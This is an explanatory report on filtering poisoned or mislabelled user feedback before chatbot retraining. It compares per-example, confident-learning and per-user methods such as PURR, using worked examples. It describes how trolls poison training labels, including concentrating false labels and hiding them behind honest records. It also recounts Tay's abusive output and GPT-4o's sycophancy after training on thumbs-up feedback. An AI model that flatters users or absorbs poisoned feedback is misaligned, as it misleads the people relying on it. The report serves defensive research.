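# Detecting poisoned human feedback with troll filters, and measuring their precision and recall

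## Chatbots that learn from users, and users who mislead them

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text by training on huge collections of it. Training can continue after a chatbot's release, because its users produce new text and many also indicate, by a click or a complaint, whether its answers were good. Developers can collect these reactions, known as feedback, and train the next version on them. Some users give feedback carelessly, and a few give false feedback on purpose. A troll filter is a procedure that flags suspect feedback so that developers can remove or correct it before training.

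### Where the feedback comes from

An utterance is one message in a conversation, from either a person or the chatbot. A label is the judgement attached to a training example, such as safe or unsafe, good or bad. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) describes live users as a source of utterance/label pairs. In this simplest picture, the developer receives a piece of text and somebody's opinion of it.

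The familiar way to collect such pairs is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in 2022, also asked for reasons. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a thumbs-down opened a menu of options: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, so one click could lead to a label, a reason and a sentence of free text. The reason matters because a thumbs-down alone doesn't distinguish a dull answer from a racist one.

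Developers can also train on conversations in which users never click a feedback button. Where both speakers play the same kind of role, a developer can train the model to imitate the human side, and Shuster and colleagues report that this brought large improvements in LIGHT, a text-adventure game. This works badly for an assistant, which would learn to make requests instead of answering them. Developers of assistants can instead try to infer approval or annoyance from the user's next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looked for this implicit feedback in two large sets of conversations, and calls it "noisy as a learning signal" in its subtitle. Differences between the two sets help explain the noise. Users in LMSYS-chat-1M had mostly come to evaluate models, and they posed more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, while users in WildChat had free access to a GPT model for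 daily tasks in exchange for their logs. A complaint from someone testing a model's limits probably means something different from a complaint by someone who needs a letter written.

Commercial developers collect the same material. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, and that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may send the entire conversation to training even after an opt-out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it may also train on material that users submit through the feedback button. It separates that feedback from the user's ID before using it. This privacy measure also matters for filtering, because a filter that judges a user's whole record needs some way to link examples from the same person.

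Shuster and colleagues grant that paid crowdworkers with careful instructions can produce good labels. But they object that the instructions then determine what the conversations are about, and that the researchers' idea of a typical conversation is unlikely to match what the public wants, which keeps changing. Paid work is also expensive and, in their view, "does not ultimately scale".

There is decent evidence that feedback improves chatbots' responses. In a controlled experiment that Shuster and colleagues summarise, crowdworkers talked to chatbots and gave feedback much as the public would. Using good/bad labels alone to steer the word choice of BlenderBot 2, the previous model, raised its share of good responses from 33.2% to 37.8% in human evaluations. Adding feedback on which internal step had gone wrong, such as a poor search query, raised the share to 47.0%. The crowdworkers were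 paid, though, so these gains show what feedback can do when people are mostly trying to help.

### Tay

Microsoft's Tay is the standard example of what hostile users can do to a chatbot, but it is a less certain example of a chatbot *learning* from them than its fame suggests.

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), a post on the message board 4chan soon encouraged readers to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Within 16 hours, Tay had tweeted more than 95,000 times, and so many of the tweets were abusive that Microsoft suspended the account.

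Trolls could have made Tay post abusive tweets in two ways. Tay would repeat text on demand when a user wrote "repeat after me", which requires no change in the model. Users' messages could also have changed what Tay later wrote to other people, and this is the kind of learning that a troll filter would protect. Nobody disputes that Tay repeated text on demand, although accounts differ on whether Microsoft had built this in as a feature. The evidence that Tay learned from trolls is weaker. IEEE Spectrum says that Tay absorbed some of their language and repeated it unprompted. It gives the example of an innocent question about whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, which Tay answered by mentioning Adolf Hitler. But Microsoft had also trained Tay on public data before the launch, and one strange sentence isn't enough to tell whether Tay learned it from that data or from users.

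Observers at the time had the same difficulty. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) first claimed that Tay was learning the trolls' phrases in real time, withdrew the claim within the day for lack of evidence, and then added a press report that only some of the offensive tweets were repetitions. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* (2016), Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, assumed that Tay worked users' text into its replies, but doubted that "learning" was the right word for "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words".

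Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay with the pitch "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Fortune, 2016). After the shutdown, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but, as Fortune noted in a second report, did not elaborate. Lee also wrote that the company had done a lot of filtering and stress-testing beforehand. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) write that it is still unclear whether the developers knew of the vulnerability before the release. They also observe that Tay could not judge the credibility of the people "teaching" it, and suggest that being able to do so might have prevented its objectionable speech. The safeguard they suggest is similar to a troll filter.

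Tay differs in two ways from the systems that troll filters are meant for. Its attackers supplied text and did not have to mislabel anything. And if Tay learned at all, it learned while it was talking. Shuster and colleagues planned instead to retrain BlenderBot 3 in successive large batches, with no live updates. That leaves time for a filter to inspect the data between collection and retraining.

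### Helpers, trolls and four kinds of label

Ju, Xu, Boureau and Weston (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, framed the problem as this report does. They divide the users of a public chatbot into helpers, who are engaged, and trolls, who are unengaged or even malicious. "Troll" is broader here than in everyday speech, and includes a bored person who clicks at random without meaning any harm. Helpers give feedback in good faith but still get some of it wrong.

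Label noise means wrong labels of any origin. Poisoned feedback is feedback that someone gives to make the trained model worse or to steer it. A filter has to handle both, along with labels that only look wrong. In the invented examples below, a chatbot produced each utterance and a user then labelled it safe or unsafe.

| What happened | Utterance | User's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
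| Honest mistake | "That lasagne was so good I could have died." | unsafe | safe |
| Careless label | "The museum opens at ten on Sundays." | unsafe | safe |
| Deliberately wrong label | "People from that estate are vermin." | safe | unsafe |
| Correct label on a hard example | "You speak so well for someone from that estate." | unsafe | unsafe |

The user who labelled the lasagne sentence was trying to help but mistook a figure of speech for talk of death. The user who labelled the museum's opening hours was pressing the same button on everything. The user who called the vermin sentence safe understood it and would like the bot to talk that way. The last user is right to call the remark unsafe, because it is an insult. But it contains no rude word, so a model that has mostly learned to associate "unsafe" with slurs and swearing would predict "safe". A correctly labelled example that a model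 finds difficult is called a hard example. A filter that only checks whether the user's label disagrees with a model's prediction may be unable to tell the hard example from the other three.

Context makes this worse. "Go on, do it" is harmless after a message about getting a haircut but alarming after one about jumping off a bridge. Research behind a dialogue-safety dataset on ParlAI, a platform for research on conversational models, found that whether language is offensive "critically depends on the dialogue context". Two people who see different amounts of the conversation may therefore label the same sentence differently without either of them trolling.

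A single wrong label teaches a model the same wrong thing whether the user gave it maliciously or by mistake. Across many labels, motive matters because honest errors tend to be scattered, while trolls can concentrate theirs. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels, 20 on each of 50 topics, and 100 (10%) are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, each topic has 2 wrong labels, and the 18 correct ones outweigh them. If trolls put all 100 errors on five topics, every label on those topics is wrong and the other 45 have no errors. Honest errors can also cluster, for example when many people misread the same idiom, so the difference is one of degree.

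Some misleading feedback falls outside all four rows. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as another reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI still considers the signal useful in many cases, but thinks it probably amplified the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This can happen without trolls, since a thumbs-up from someone who enjoyed being flattered truthfully reports what that person liked. A filter designed to find false labels would therefore not be expected to remove it.

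### Toxic utterances and wrong labels

Classifiers for foul language are easy to find, and trolls often use such language. But these classifiers detect whether an utterance is toxic, not whether its label is wrong.

A user might write "No, you moron, it's Canberra" and give a thumbs-down to an answer that named Sydney as the capital of Australia. The message is rude, but the label is correct, and developers want this kind of correction from the public. Another user might write "Thank you, what a thoughtful reply" and give a thumbs-up to an answer that told a diabetic to skip their insulin. A toxicity filter would discard the first user's feedback and keep the second's.

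The effect of a toxic message on training depends on how the developer uses it. If the model learns by imitating the human side of the conversation, an insult is bad training data whatever its label. If the model is a safety classifier, which sorts messages into safe and unsafe, an insult labelled "unsafe" is useful, and without any insults in its training data the classifier couldn't learn to recognise them. BlenderBot 3's safety classifier learned from collections of toxic text, including a set of toxic comments from Wikipedia. An insult labelled "safe" or a harmless remark labelled "unsafe" would damage such a classifier.

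Researchers do not always distinguish unsafe messages from incorrect labels. Shuster and colleagues write that a filter may assess whether an utterance is safe "and/or" whether its label is correct, and they illustrate troll detection by identifying a troll from the toxicity of that user's messages. Toxicity is a reasonable test when abusive messages are the problem, but it detects users who lie only to the extent that they also write toxic messages.

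### What a filter has to do

Each training example can be written as a triple (*x*, *y*, *u*), where user *u* gave utterance *x* the label *y*. The example is bad if *y* differs from the correct label *y*\*, which the developer does not have. The filter scores every example using the data available to the developer, and flags those whose score passes a chosen threshold. The model then trains on *D* without *F*, where *D* is the whole collection and *F* is the flagged part.

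The simplest option is to remove flagged examples. If there are only two possible labels, a developer can instead reverse the flagged ones. This corrects an example if the flag was right but mislabels a good one if the flag was wrong, whereas removal would only lose the good example. The triple doesn't include the user's motive, so a filter can at best infer it from patterns, such as the other labels that the same *u* has given.

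A public chatbot gets feedback from an unknown mix of helpers and trolls, and the developer has to separate them without knowing the correct labels. If every user were a helper, the developer could train on everything and tolerate occasional mistakes, and if every user always lied about whether an example was safe, reversing every label would give a perfect dataset. To compare methods for the mixed case, Ju and colleagues built a benchmark, SafetyMix, in which the experimenters decide who the trolls are. They need to know this to count a filter's mistakes. Good examples that the filter flags lower its precision, and bad examples that it misses lower its recall.

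## Flagging one utterance at a time

The simplest filters judge each training example without considering who sent it. The developer doesn't have the correct labels, so these filters need a substitute, usually a classifier's prediction. If a classifier trained on thousands of users' labels predicts that a message is unsafe, a user who labelled it safe may be wrong.

### Withholding labels from the model

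This comparison only works if the classifier hasn't already learned the label it is checking. A neural network that trains for long enough memorises its training labels, including the wrong ones, and its predictions then match nearly all of them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using image classifiers whose training labels were between 8% and 58% wrong. After two passes through the data, the share of labels that differed from the models' predictions was within three percentage points of the true share of wrong labels. After 40 passes, only 0.0–1.9% differed, so the data would have looked almost clean.

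One remedy is to prevent memorisation. In *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*, Müller and Markert (2019) train on all the data but stop early and randomly switch off parts of the network during training. Cross-validation is more direct, because the model never trains on the label it checks.

Cross-validation is a standard way to estimate how well a model will perform on new data. The developer shuffles the examples and divides them into *k* equal parts, called folds. A model trains on all but one fold, then predicts the labels in the remaining fold. The developer repeats this with a new model until each fold has been left out once. With 200 examples and *k* = 5, each model trains on 160 examples and predicts the labels of the other 40. After five rounds, every example has one prediction, from a model that did not train on it. A filter uses these predictions individually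 instead of averaging their errors to estimate performance.

Duplicates can make this method fail. If a troll sends the same insult 20 times and labels it safe each time, the copies will probably land in different folds. The model that checks one copy has then trained on others with the same false label. A developer should remove duplicates first, or at least keep all copies in one fold.

### Removing or flipping the labels that disagree

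Ju and colleagues, in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, build their per-example filter on cross-validation. They first set aside a few examples as a validation set, which they use to decide when a model should stop training. The filter then has four steps:

1. Split the remaining examples into *k* folds and train *k* models, each with a different fold withheld.
2. Compare each model's predictions with the users' labels in its withheld fold. Where they disagree, either remove the example or flip its label. Then put the folds back together.
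3. Train another model on this corrected training set and use it to correct the validation set in the same way.
4. Train the final classifier on the corrected data.

Step 3 is necessary because the validation labels also come from users. If many of them were false, the developer would stop training at the point where the classifier best imitated the trolls. The procedure trains *k* + 2 models, which takes little compute for a small safety classifier but would take a lot for a large language model. Brodley and Friedl used the same basic idea in 1999, when they had several kinds of classifier vote on withheld labels.

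The table shows the first two steps applied to six utterances, with three folds. The utterances and probabilities are invented. Six examples are too few to train a classifier, so assume these belong to a larger collection.

| Fold | Utterance | User's label | Correct label | Predicted probability of "unsafe" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The last bus leaves at half past eleven." | safe | safe | 0.03 | keep |
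| 1 | "Shut up, you worthless cow." | safe | unsafe | 0.96 | flag |
| 2 | "I'm going to kill it at karaoke tonight." | safe | safe | 0.70 | flag |
| 2 | "Tomatoes need plenty of sun." | unsafe | safe | 0.06 | flag |
| 3 | "Nobody would notice if you stopped turning up." | safe | unsafe | 0.20 | keep |
| 3 | "You're too stupid to argue with." | unsafe | unsafe | 0.88 | keep |

The filter correctly flags the labels on the cow insult and the tomatoes. It is wrong about the karaoke message, which the model misclassified because of the word "kill". It also misses the false label on "Nobody would notice", because that message contains no abusive word and the model's prediction matched the troll's label.

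Removing the flagged examples leaves three, one of them labelled wrongly. Flipping their labels instead keeps all six, with two labelled wrongly, including the karaoke message, which a helper had labelled correctly. In this example, either method reduces the share of wrong labels from half to a third.

When there are only two possible labels, flipping each label that disagrees with the model's prediction is the same as replacing every user's label with the prediction. The users' labels still affect the final classifier, but only through the *k* models trained on them. Removal also leaves only labels that match the predictions, but it drops the disputed examples instead of relabeling them.

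### The trust score

A plain comparison treats a predicted probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Ju and colleagues also define a graded score, which they use in a method that takes the user's other messages into account. Let *y* be 1 if the user's label is "unsafe" and 0 if it is "safe", and let *p* be the predicted probability of "unsafe" from the model that did not train on the example. The trust score is

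*f* = *y*·*p* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *p*).

One of the two terms is always zero. If the user chose "unsafe", *f* equals *p*, and if the user chose "safe", it equals 1 − *p*, so *f* is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label. The cow insult, labelled safe, gets 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, and the tomato message, labelled unsafe, gets 0.06. The karaoke message gets 0.30, "Nobody would notice" 0.80, and the correctly labelled "too stupid" 0.88.

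Flagging everything below 0.5 reproduces the disagreement filter. A threshold of 0.1 would flag the cow insult and the tomatoes but not the karaoke message. A threshold of 0.85 would catch all three false labels but would flag the karaoke message again.

Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that a network can output a high probability even when it is uncertain. A score of 0.80 therefore does not mean the label has an 80% chance of being right. Jakubik and colleagues run the network many times with random parts switched off and account for the uncertainty of the resulting predictions, which improved the detection of wrong labels in their image experiments.

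### Why helpers have to outweigh trolls

The models that check the labels are themselves trained on labels from the same mix of users, including trolls. Suppose a share *r* of all labels is flipped at random. A well-trained model will then give an unsafe message a probability of about 1 − *r* of being unsafe, and a safe message a probability of about *r*. If *r* is 0.3, the model is less confident than it would be with clean labels, but its predictions are still on the correct side of 0.5. If *r* is 0.5, the labels contain no information. If *r* is 0.7, the model learns to classify safe messages as unsafe and unsafe messages as safe, so the filter will remove the helpers' labels.

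Ju and colleagues found the same turning point when they trained a classifier without any filter. With half the labels flipped, it did about as well as chance. In their standard troll setting, half the users are trolls who flip 80% of their labels, so 40% of all labels are wrong and only a small majority are correct.

The filter can still fail when most labels are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are unsafe, and 70 of those insult people from a particular housing estate. Trolls label 60 of the 70 insults safe, and every other label is correct, so only 6% of the labels are wrong. But when a model checks one of the estate insults, about six in seven of the similar messages it trained on were labelled "safe", so it predicts "safe". The filter then keeps the trolls' 60 false labels and removes the helpers' 10 correct ones.

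*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) formalizes this local requirement. For safety labels, let ρ₊(*x*) be the chance that an unsafe message like *x* gets the label "safe", and ρ₋(*x*) the chance that a safe message like *x* gets the label "unsafe". The sum ρ₊(*x*) + ρ₋(*x*) must be below 1 for every *x*, not just on average, so that the label "unsafe" is still more common on unsafe messages than on safe ones.

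For the disagreement filter to work, each of the two chances must also be below one half. For the estate insults, ρ₊ is 60/70, or about 0.86, while ρ₋ is 0. Their sum is below 1, so the labels still carry some information, but a filter with a cut-off of one half cannot use it.

### Soft bootstrapping

Removing an example is a drastic response to a doubtful label. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, proposed a milder one for image recognition, and Ju and colleagues include it in their comparison. It keeps every example but changes what the model should learn from it. The new target is

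β·*t* + (1 − β)·*q*,

where *t* is the given label, written as 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, *q* is the model's current prediction, and β is the weight of the given label. Take the cow insult again, which a troll labelled safe and which the model considers safe with a probability of only 0.04. With β = 0.95, the target is no longer 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe" but 0.952 and 0.048.

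The training objective in both papers is

*L* = Σₖ [β*t*ₖ + (1 − β)*q*ₖ] log(*q*ₖ),

where the sum runs over the classes. As printed, this cannot serve as a loss, which is a quantity that training makes as small as possible. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so minimising this expression would push the model's predictions away from the targets. It needs a minus sign in front, which is probably just missing by mistake, since Reed and colleagues include one in their formulas for object detection. With the sign corrected and natural logarithms, the loss for the cow insult is 3.07, compared with 3.22 in ordinary training. The false label therefore still has most of its influence.

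The corrected loss is β times the ordinary loss plus (1 − β) times the entropy of the prediction, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. All of the correction comes from the entropy term, which rewards confident predictions, whatever they are. If a programmer treats the mixed target as a constant when calculating each update, the terms in *q* cancel, leaving ordinary training with its steps scaled down by β.

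Reed and colleagues also tried a "hard" version, which replaces *q* with 1 for the most probable class and 0 for the rest. On handwritten digits with scrambled labels, the best settings were β = 0.95 for the soft version and 0.8 for the hard one. The hard version was much better than ordinary training, while the soft version was only slightly better. In recognising emotions in faces, the hard version raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8%, and the soft version raised it to 85.6%. Reed and colleagues warn that a model that gives too little weight to its labels could become a "delusional agent".

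Soft bootstrapping doesn't withhold anything, so it has no protection against memorisation. As the model fits a false label, *q* moves towards *t*, and the mixed target turns back into the false label. *L2B* (2022) similarly criticises the method for applying one hand-picked β to every example, which does not prevent the model from fitting the wrong labels. The method flags nothing, so it has no precision or recall, and a developer can only judge it by the classifier it produces.

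### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) keeps the withheld predictions but replaces the fixed cut-off of one half with a separate threshold for each class. The threshold for "unsafe" is the average probability of "unsafe" that the models predict for messages users labelled unsafe. The threshold for "safe" is the corresponding average for messages labelled safe. If a model generally gives "unsafe" low probabilities, that threshold will be low, and a fairly modest probability will pass it.

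For each example, the method finds each class whose predicted probability reaches that class's threshold. The most probable of these becomes the example's likely label. If no class reaches its threshold, the method leaves the example out. It counts the remaining examples in a matrix by given label and likely label. Examples off the diagonal, where the two labels differ, are suspected label errors.

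The 1,000 messages from before show why this helps. Suppose now that trolls pick 60 of the 100 unsafe messages at random and label them safe, and that all other labels are correct. An ideal model would predict exactly how often users give each label to safe and unsafe messages. It cannot distinguish the unsafe messages the trolls picked from the others, so it gives all 100 a 0.4 probability of being labelled unsafe, and gives the safe messages a probability of 0.

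The disagreement filter would do badly here because the prediction is "safe" for every message. It would keep the 60 false labels and flag the 40 correct "unsafe" labels. Confident learning sets the threshold for "unsafe" at 0.4 and the threshold for "safe" at 0.975, the average of 900 messages at 1 and 60 at 0.6. An unsafe message that a troll labelled safe has a predicted probability of 0.4 for "unsafe", which meets the threshold, and 0.6 for "safe", which does not, so its likely label is "unsafe".

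| User's label | Likely safe | Likely unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 900 | 60 |
| unsafe | 0 | 40 |

The method finds all 60 false labels and flags no correct ones. It would do worse with a real model, whose predictions for the unsafe messages would scatter around 0.4, because it would miss false labels whose predictions fell below the threshold.

The developer can remove the suspects directly or use the matrix to decide how many examples to remove from each class. In the second method, the developer scales up each row of the matrix to include the uncounted examples, estimates the number of errors in each class, and removes that many examples, starting with those whose given label has the lowest predicted probability. Northcutt and colleagues call this probability self-confidence, and with two classes it is the same as the trust score *f*. The final model then trains on the remaining examples,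 with extra weight for classes that lost many.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the wrong labels if the prediction errors are small enough and users give each label most often to the class it belongs to. For two classes, the second requirement means ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1, so confident learning can still work when trolls mislabel more than half of one class. But the proof also assumes the chance of an error depends only on the message's correct class.

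Müller and Markert illustrate this assumption with cats. Annotators who confuse lions with leopards but not with trees make errors that depend on the class. If they mistake only big yellowish cats for lions, and never black ones, their errors also depend on the individual picture. Northcutt and colleagues consider the class-only assumption reasonable for many datasets, and it is often a fair approximation for honest mistakes. But it can fail even for those. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a statistical test showing that label errors in Clothing1M, a widely used real-world dataset, depend on the individual example.

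A troll can break the assumption by choosing which messages to mislabel. In the earlier example, trolls labelled 60 of the 70 estate insults safe. As in the random case, 60 of the 100 unsafe messages have the wrong label, so the error rate for each class is the same. But because users now rarely label estate insults unsafe, the model gives each one a probability of only 10/70, or about 0.14, of being labelled unsafe. It gives the other 30 unsafe messages a probability of 1. The threshold for "unsafe" rises to 0.79, and the one for "safe" is 0.99. The estate insults reach neither threshold, so the method leaves them out of the count and finds none of the 60 false labels. It does keep the helpers' 10 correct labels, which the disagreement filter would have removed.

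Confident learning also makes mistakes on data without trolls. When Northcutt and colleagues applied it to Amazon reviews, most of the flags looked reasonable, but sarcasm misled their simple text classifier, which predicted five stars for the one-star review "So this is what today's music has become?" In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), crowdworkers checked flagged labels from ten datasets and found that on average only 51% were wrong. The method can also miss most of the errors. With its default settings, it found less than a quarter of the label errors in the scanned documents studied in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026).

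### Scoring the text without the label

All of these methods need a label to check, but the users in Ju and colleagues' real conversations with BlenderBot 3 had not labelled their own messages. The researchers therefore used a safety classifier already trained on existing collections of safe and toxic text, and took its probability directly as each message's score. This method needs no folds and doesn't depend on helpers being in the majority, because the classifier was not trained on the new users' data.

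However, like any toxicity score, this one cannot show whether a label is wrong, because the formula no longer includes *y*. If the six invented utterances had the same probabilities as before, a filter that removed every probably unsafe message would discard the karaoke message and "You're too stupid to argue with", although their labels are correct. It would keep the message about tomatoes, which has a false label.

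A toxicity score also misses messages that are unhelpful without being toxic, such as random text or a reply that ignores the question. In the BlenderBot 3 sample, more than half of the human messages that crowdworkers judged poor quality were not rude or inappropriate.

If users did supply labels, a developer could bring them back into the comparison by using the ready-made classifier's probability as *p* in the trust score. Northcutt and colleagues did something similar with over a million web images, using an existing model that had never trained on those images' labels. The search for errors took three minutes on a laptop. With the probabilities in the table, this method would catch the false label on the tomato utterance. It would still miss the one on "Nobody would notice if you stopped turning up", because the classifier's harmless rating matches the troll's label.

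## Using a user's whole record

If the troll who labelled "Nobody would notice if you stopped turning up" safe had also labelled five obvious insults safe, a developer would have good reason to distrust that label, even though it matched the classifier's prediction. Conversely, the helper who correctly labelled the karaoke message safe looks much less suspicious if nearly all of that person's other labels match the model's predictions.

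### Why one disagreement says little

Suppose the model that checks the labels is right about 90% of messages and helpers never make mistakes. Trolls flip 80% of their labels, as in the standard troll setting of *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. For 100 labels from each kind of user, the expected counts are:

| Labels | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
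| Helper's correct labels | 90 | 10 |
| Troll's correct labels | 18 | 2 |
| Troll's false labels | 8 | 72 |

When the model disagrees with a helper's label here, the model is wrong, but when it disagrees with a troll's label, the label is false in 72 of 74 cases. The developer doesn't know which users are trolls, so they can't tell from a disagreement alone whether the model or the label is wrong.

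A single disagreement with the model doesn't help much in identifying trolls if they are rare. Among 1,000 users, 100 of them trolls, the first label would differ from the model's for about 74 trolls and 90 helpers. But the first three labels would all differ from the model's for about 41 trolls and only one helper.

This calculation assumes the model's mistakes are independent, but they may not be. If a helper writes mostly in a slang that the model misreads, three of their labels in a row could differ from the model's even if all three are correct.

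### Three filters

Ju and colleagues tested three filters that use a user's whole record and found that they generally worked better than judging examples separately. All three start from the same withheld predictions as the per-example filter, so they also depend on helpers outweighing trolls. It is preferable to keep each user's examples in one fold, because otherwise the model that checks a troll's label will have trained on that troll's other labels.

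**Per-user removal** discards everything from a user if the share of their labels that disagree with the model's predictions exceeds a threshold θ. With θ = 0.5, it would remove all 100 of the troll's labels in the table, 20 of them correct, and keep all 100 of the helper's. The per-example filter would keep 8 of the troll's false labels and remove 10 of the helper's correct ones. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used per-user removal on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback for BlenderBot 3x in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*.

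The right θ depends on the model's error rate as well as the users. If the model is wrong about a quarter of all messages, its predictions will differ from about a quarter of a perfect helper's labels, and a θ of 0.2 would remove most helpers.

**Per-user plus per-example removal** first drops users above θ, then drops any remaining label that conflicts with the model's prediction. The second step can catch honest mistakes and occasional lies from users below θ. But a good record no longer protects a user's labels, so in the table this method would remove the helper's 10 correct labels.

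**Soft per-user robust removal**, or PURR, combines both kinds of evidence in one score:

score(*x*) = α·*f*(*x*) + (1 − α)·*g*.

Here *f* is the example's trust score, the probability that the model gives to the user's label, and *g* is the mean trust score of the same user's other examples. The weight α sets how much the example itself counts. The filter removes the example if its combined score falls below a threshold.

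Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5. The karaoke label has a trust score of 0.30. If the helper's other labels average 0.85, the combined score is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.575, and the filter keeps the label. Suppose also that a troll labels "People like you always have an excuse" safe, and the model, which is uncertain about the message, gives this label a trust score of 0.60. If the troll's other labels average 0.30, the combined score is 0.45, and the filter removes the label. The per-example filter would remove the helper's label and keep the troll's.

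The next table adds three more labels from the same two users and compares the methods. The comparison assumes that θ lies between the two users' disagreement rates.

| User | Utterance and label | Label is | *f* | Per example | Per user | Per user plus per example | PURR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helper | karaoke message, safe | correct | 0.30 | remove | keep | remove | keep (0.575) |
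| helper | lasagne sentence, unsafe | false | 0.10 | remove | keep | remove | remove (0.475) |
| troll | "always have an excuse", safe | false | 0.60 | keep | remove | remove | remove (0.45) |
| troll | "Nobody would notice", safe | false | 0.80 | keep | remove | remove | keep (0.55) |
| troll | time of the last bus, safe | correct | 0.97 | keep | remove | remove | keep (0.635) |

With these settings, PURR keeps an example whenever *f* and *g* add up to at least 1. It removes the helper's labels only if their trust score is below 0.15, and keeps the troll's labels only if their score is 0.70 or above. This keeps the troll's correct label about the bus but lets "Nobody would notice" through again. Lowering α to 0.25 would remove that example, but PURR would then remove everything from this troll and nothing from this helper, just like per-user removal.

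Ju and colleagues write that α = 0 gives back the per-example method, but their printed formula does this at α = 1, where *g* drops out. At α = 0, the formula uses only the user's other labels. The text and the formula probably define α in opposite directions. The instructions published with the code don't settle which is right, because they refer readers back to the paper for this step. Anyone who reuses a value of α from the paper should check whether it weights the example or the user's other labels.

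### Ten labels or a hundred

*Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) compares a worker who got 1 of 3 tasks wrong with one who got 10 of 30 wrong. Both have an estimated error rate of one third, but the first may have just been unlucky.

The binomial distribution shows how much luck matters. It gives the probability of each possible number of disagreements in *n* labels, if every label has the same independent chance of a disagreement. From an observed disagreement rate *p̂*, the Wilson score interval then gives a range of plausible values for the user's true rate:

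[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The first row below applies this to a user with a 30% disagreement rate. The other rows show how often per-user removal with θ = 0.3 would make each kind of mistake.

| | 10 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for an observed rate of 30% | 11% to 60% | 22% to 40% |
| Chance of removing a helper whose true rate is 20% | 12% | 0.6% |
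| Chance of keeping a troll whose true rate is 40% | 38% | 2.5% |

After ten labels, a measured rate of 30% could come from an excellent helper or from someone who lies roughly half the time. With 100 labels, the interval around that rate is a little under three times narrower, because its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels.

Joglekar and colleagues propose "conservative eviction", which drops a worker only if the lower end of the interval exceeds the threshold. With θ = 0.3 and 95% intervals, a user with 4 disagreements in 10 labels would stay because the interval starts at 17%, while a user with 40 in 100 would be dropped because it starts at 31%. In simulations that penalised both keeping bad workers and losing good ones, conservative eviction did better than a plain cut-off at most thresholds. The two did about equally well at their best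 thresholds, so the main advantage of conservative eviction was that it reduced the harm from a badly chosen threshold.

This caution also protects trolls with short records, and most records on public platforms are short. Xu and colleagues report that only 31% of BlenderBot 3's users gave any feedback. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. When Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described it in *Chatbot Arena*, it had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three each.

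*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) reports a median of eight votes per user on a similar site for computer-generated 3D objects. The site flags users whose votes differ from the community consensus so much that it would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 cases. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. But if ordinary users agree with the consensus on 70% of votes, a user who cast eight votes, all against the consensus, would not be flagged, because an ordinary user would do the same about 7 times in 100,000. The small number of flags is therefore weak evidence that everyone else was honest.

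PURR also can't calculate *g* for a user's only label, because there are no other examples to calculate it from. One standard remedy is to give everyone a few imaginary labels with average trust. With ten of these at 0.75, a user whose two other real labels average 0.15 gets a *g* of 0.65, while a user with 100 other real labels at the same average gets 0.20. The result for a newcomer's label then depends mostly on the example itself, and the user's record counts for more as it grows.

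### Part-time trolls and shared accounts

A troll who labels most examples honestly can use that record to hide false labels. Suppose a user gives 85 honest labels with a trust score of 0.90 each, then labels 15 insults about one housing estate as safe, with a trust score of 0.25 each. The user's disagreement rate is about 0.15, well below a θ of 0.3. PURR with α = 0.5 gives each false label a score of about 0.53 and keeps it, although the per-example filter would have caught all 15.

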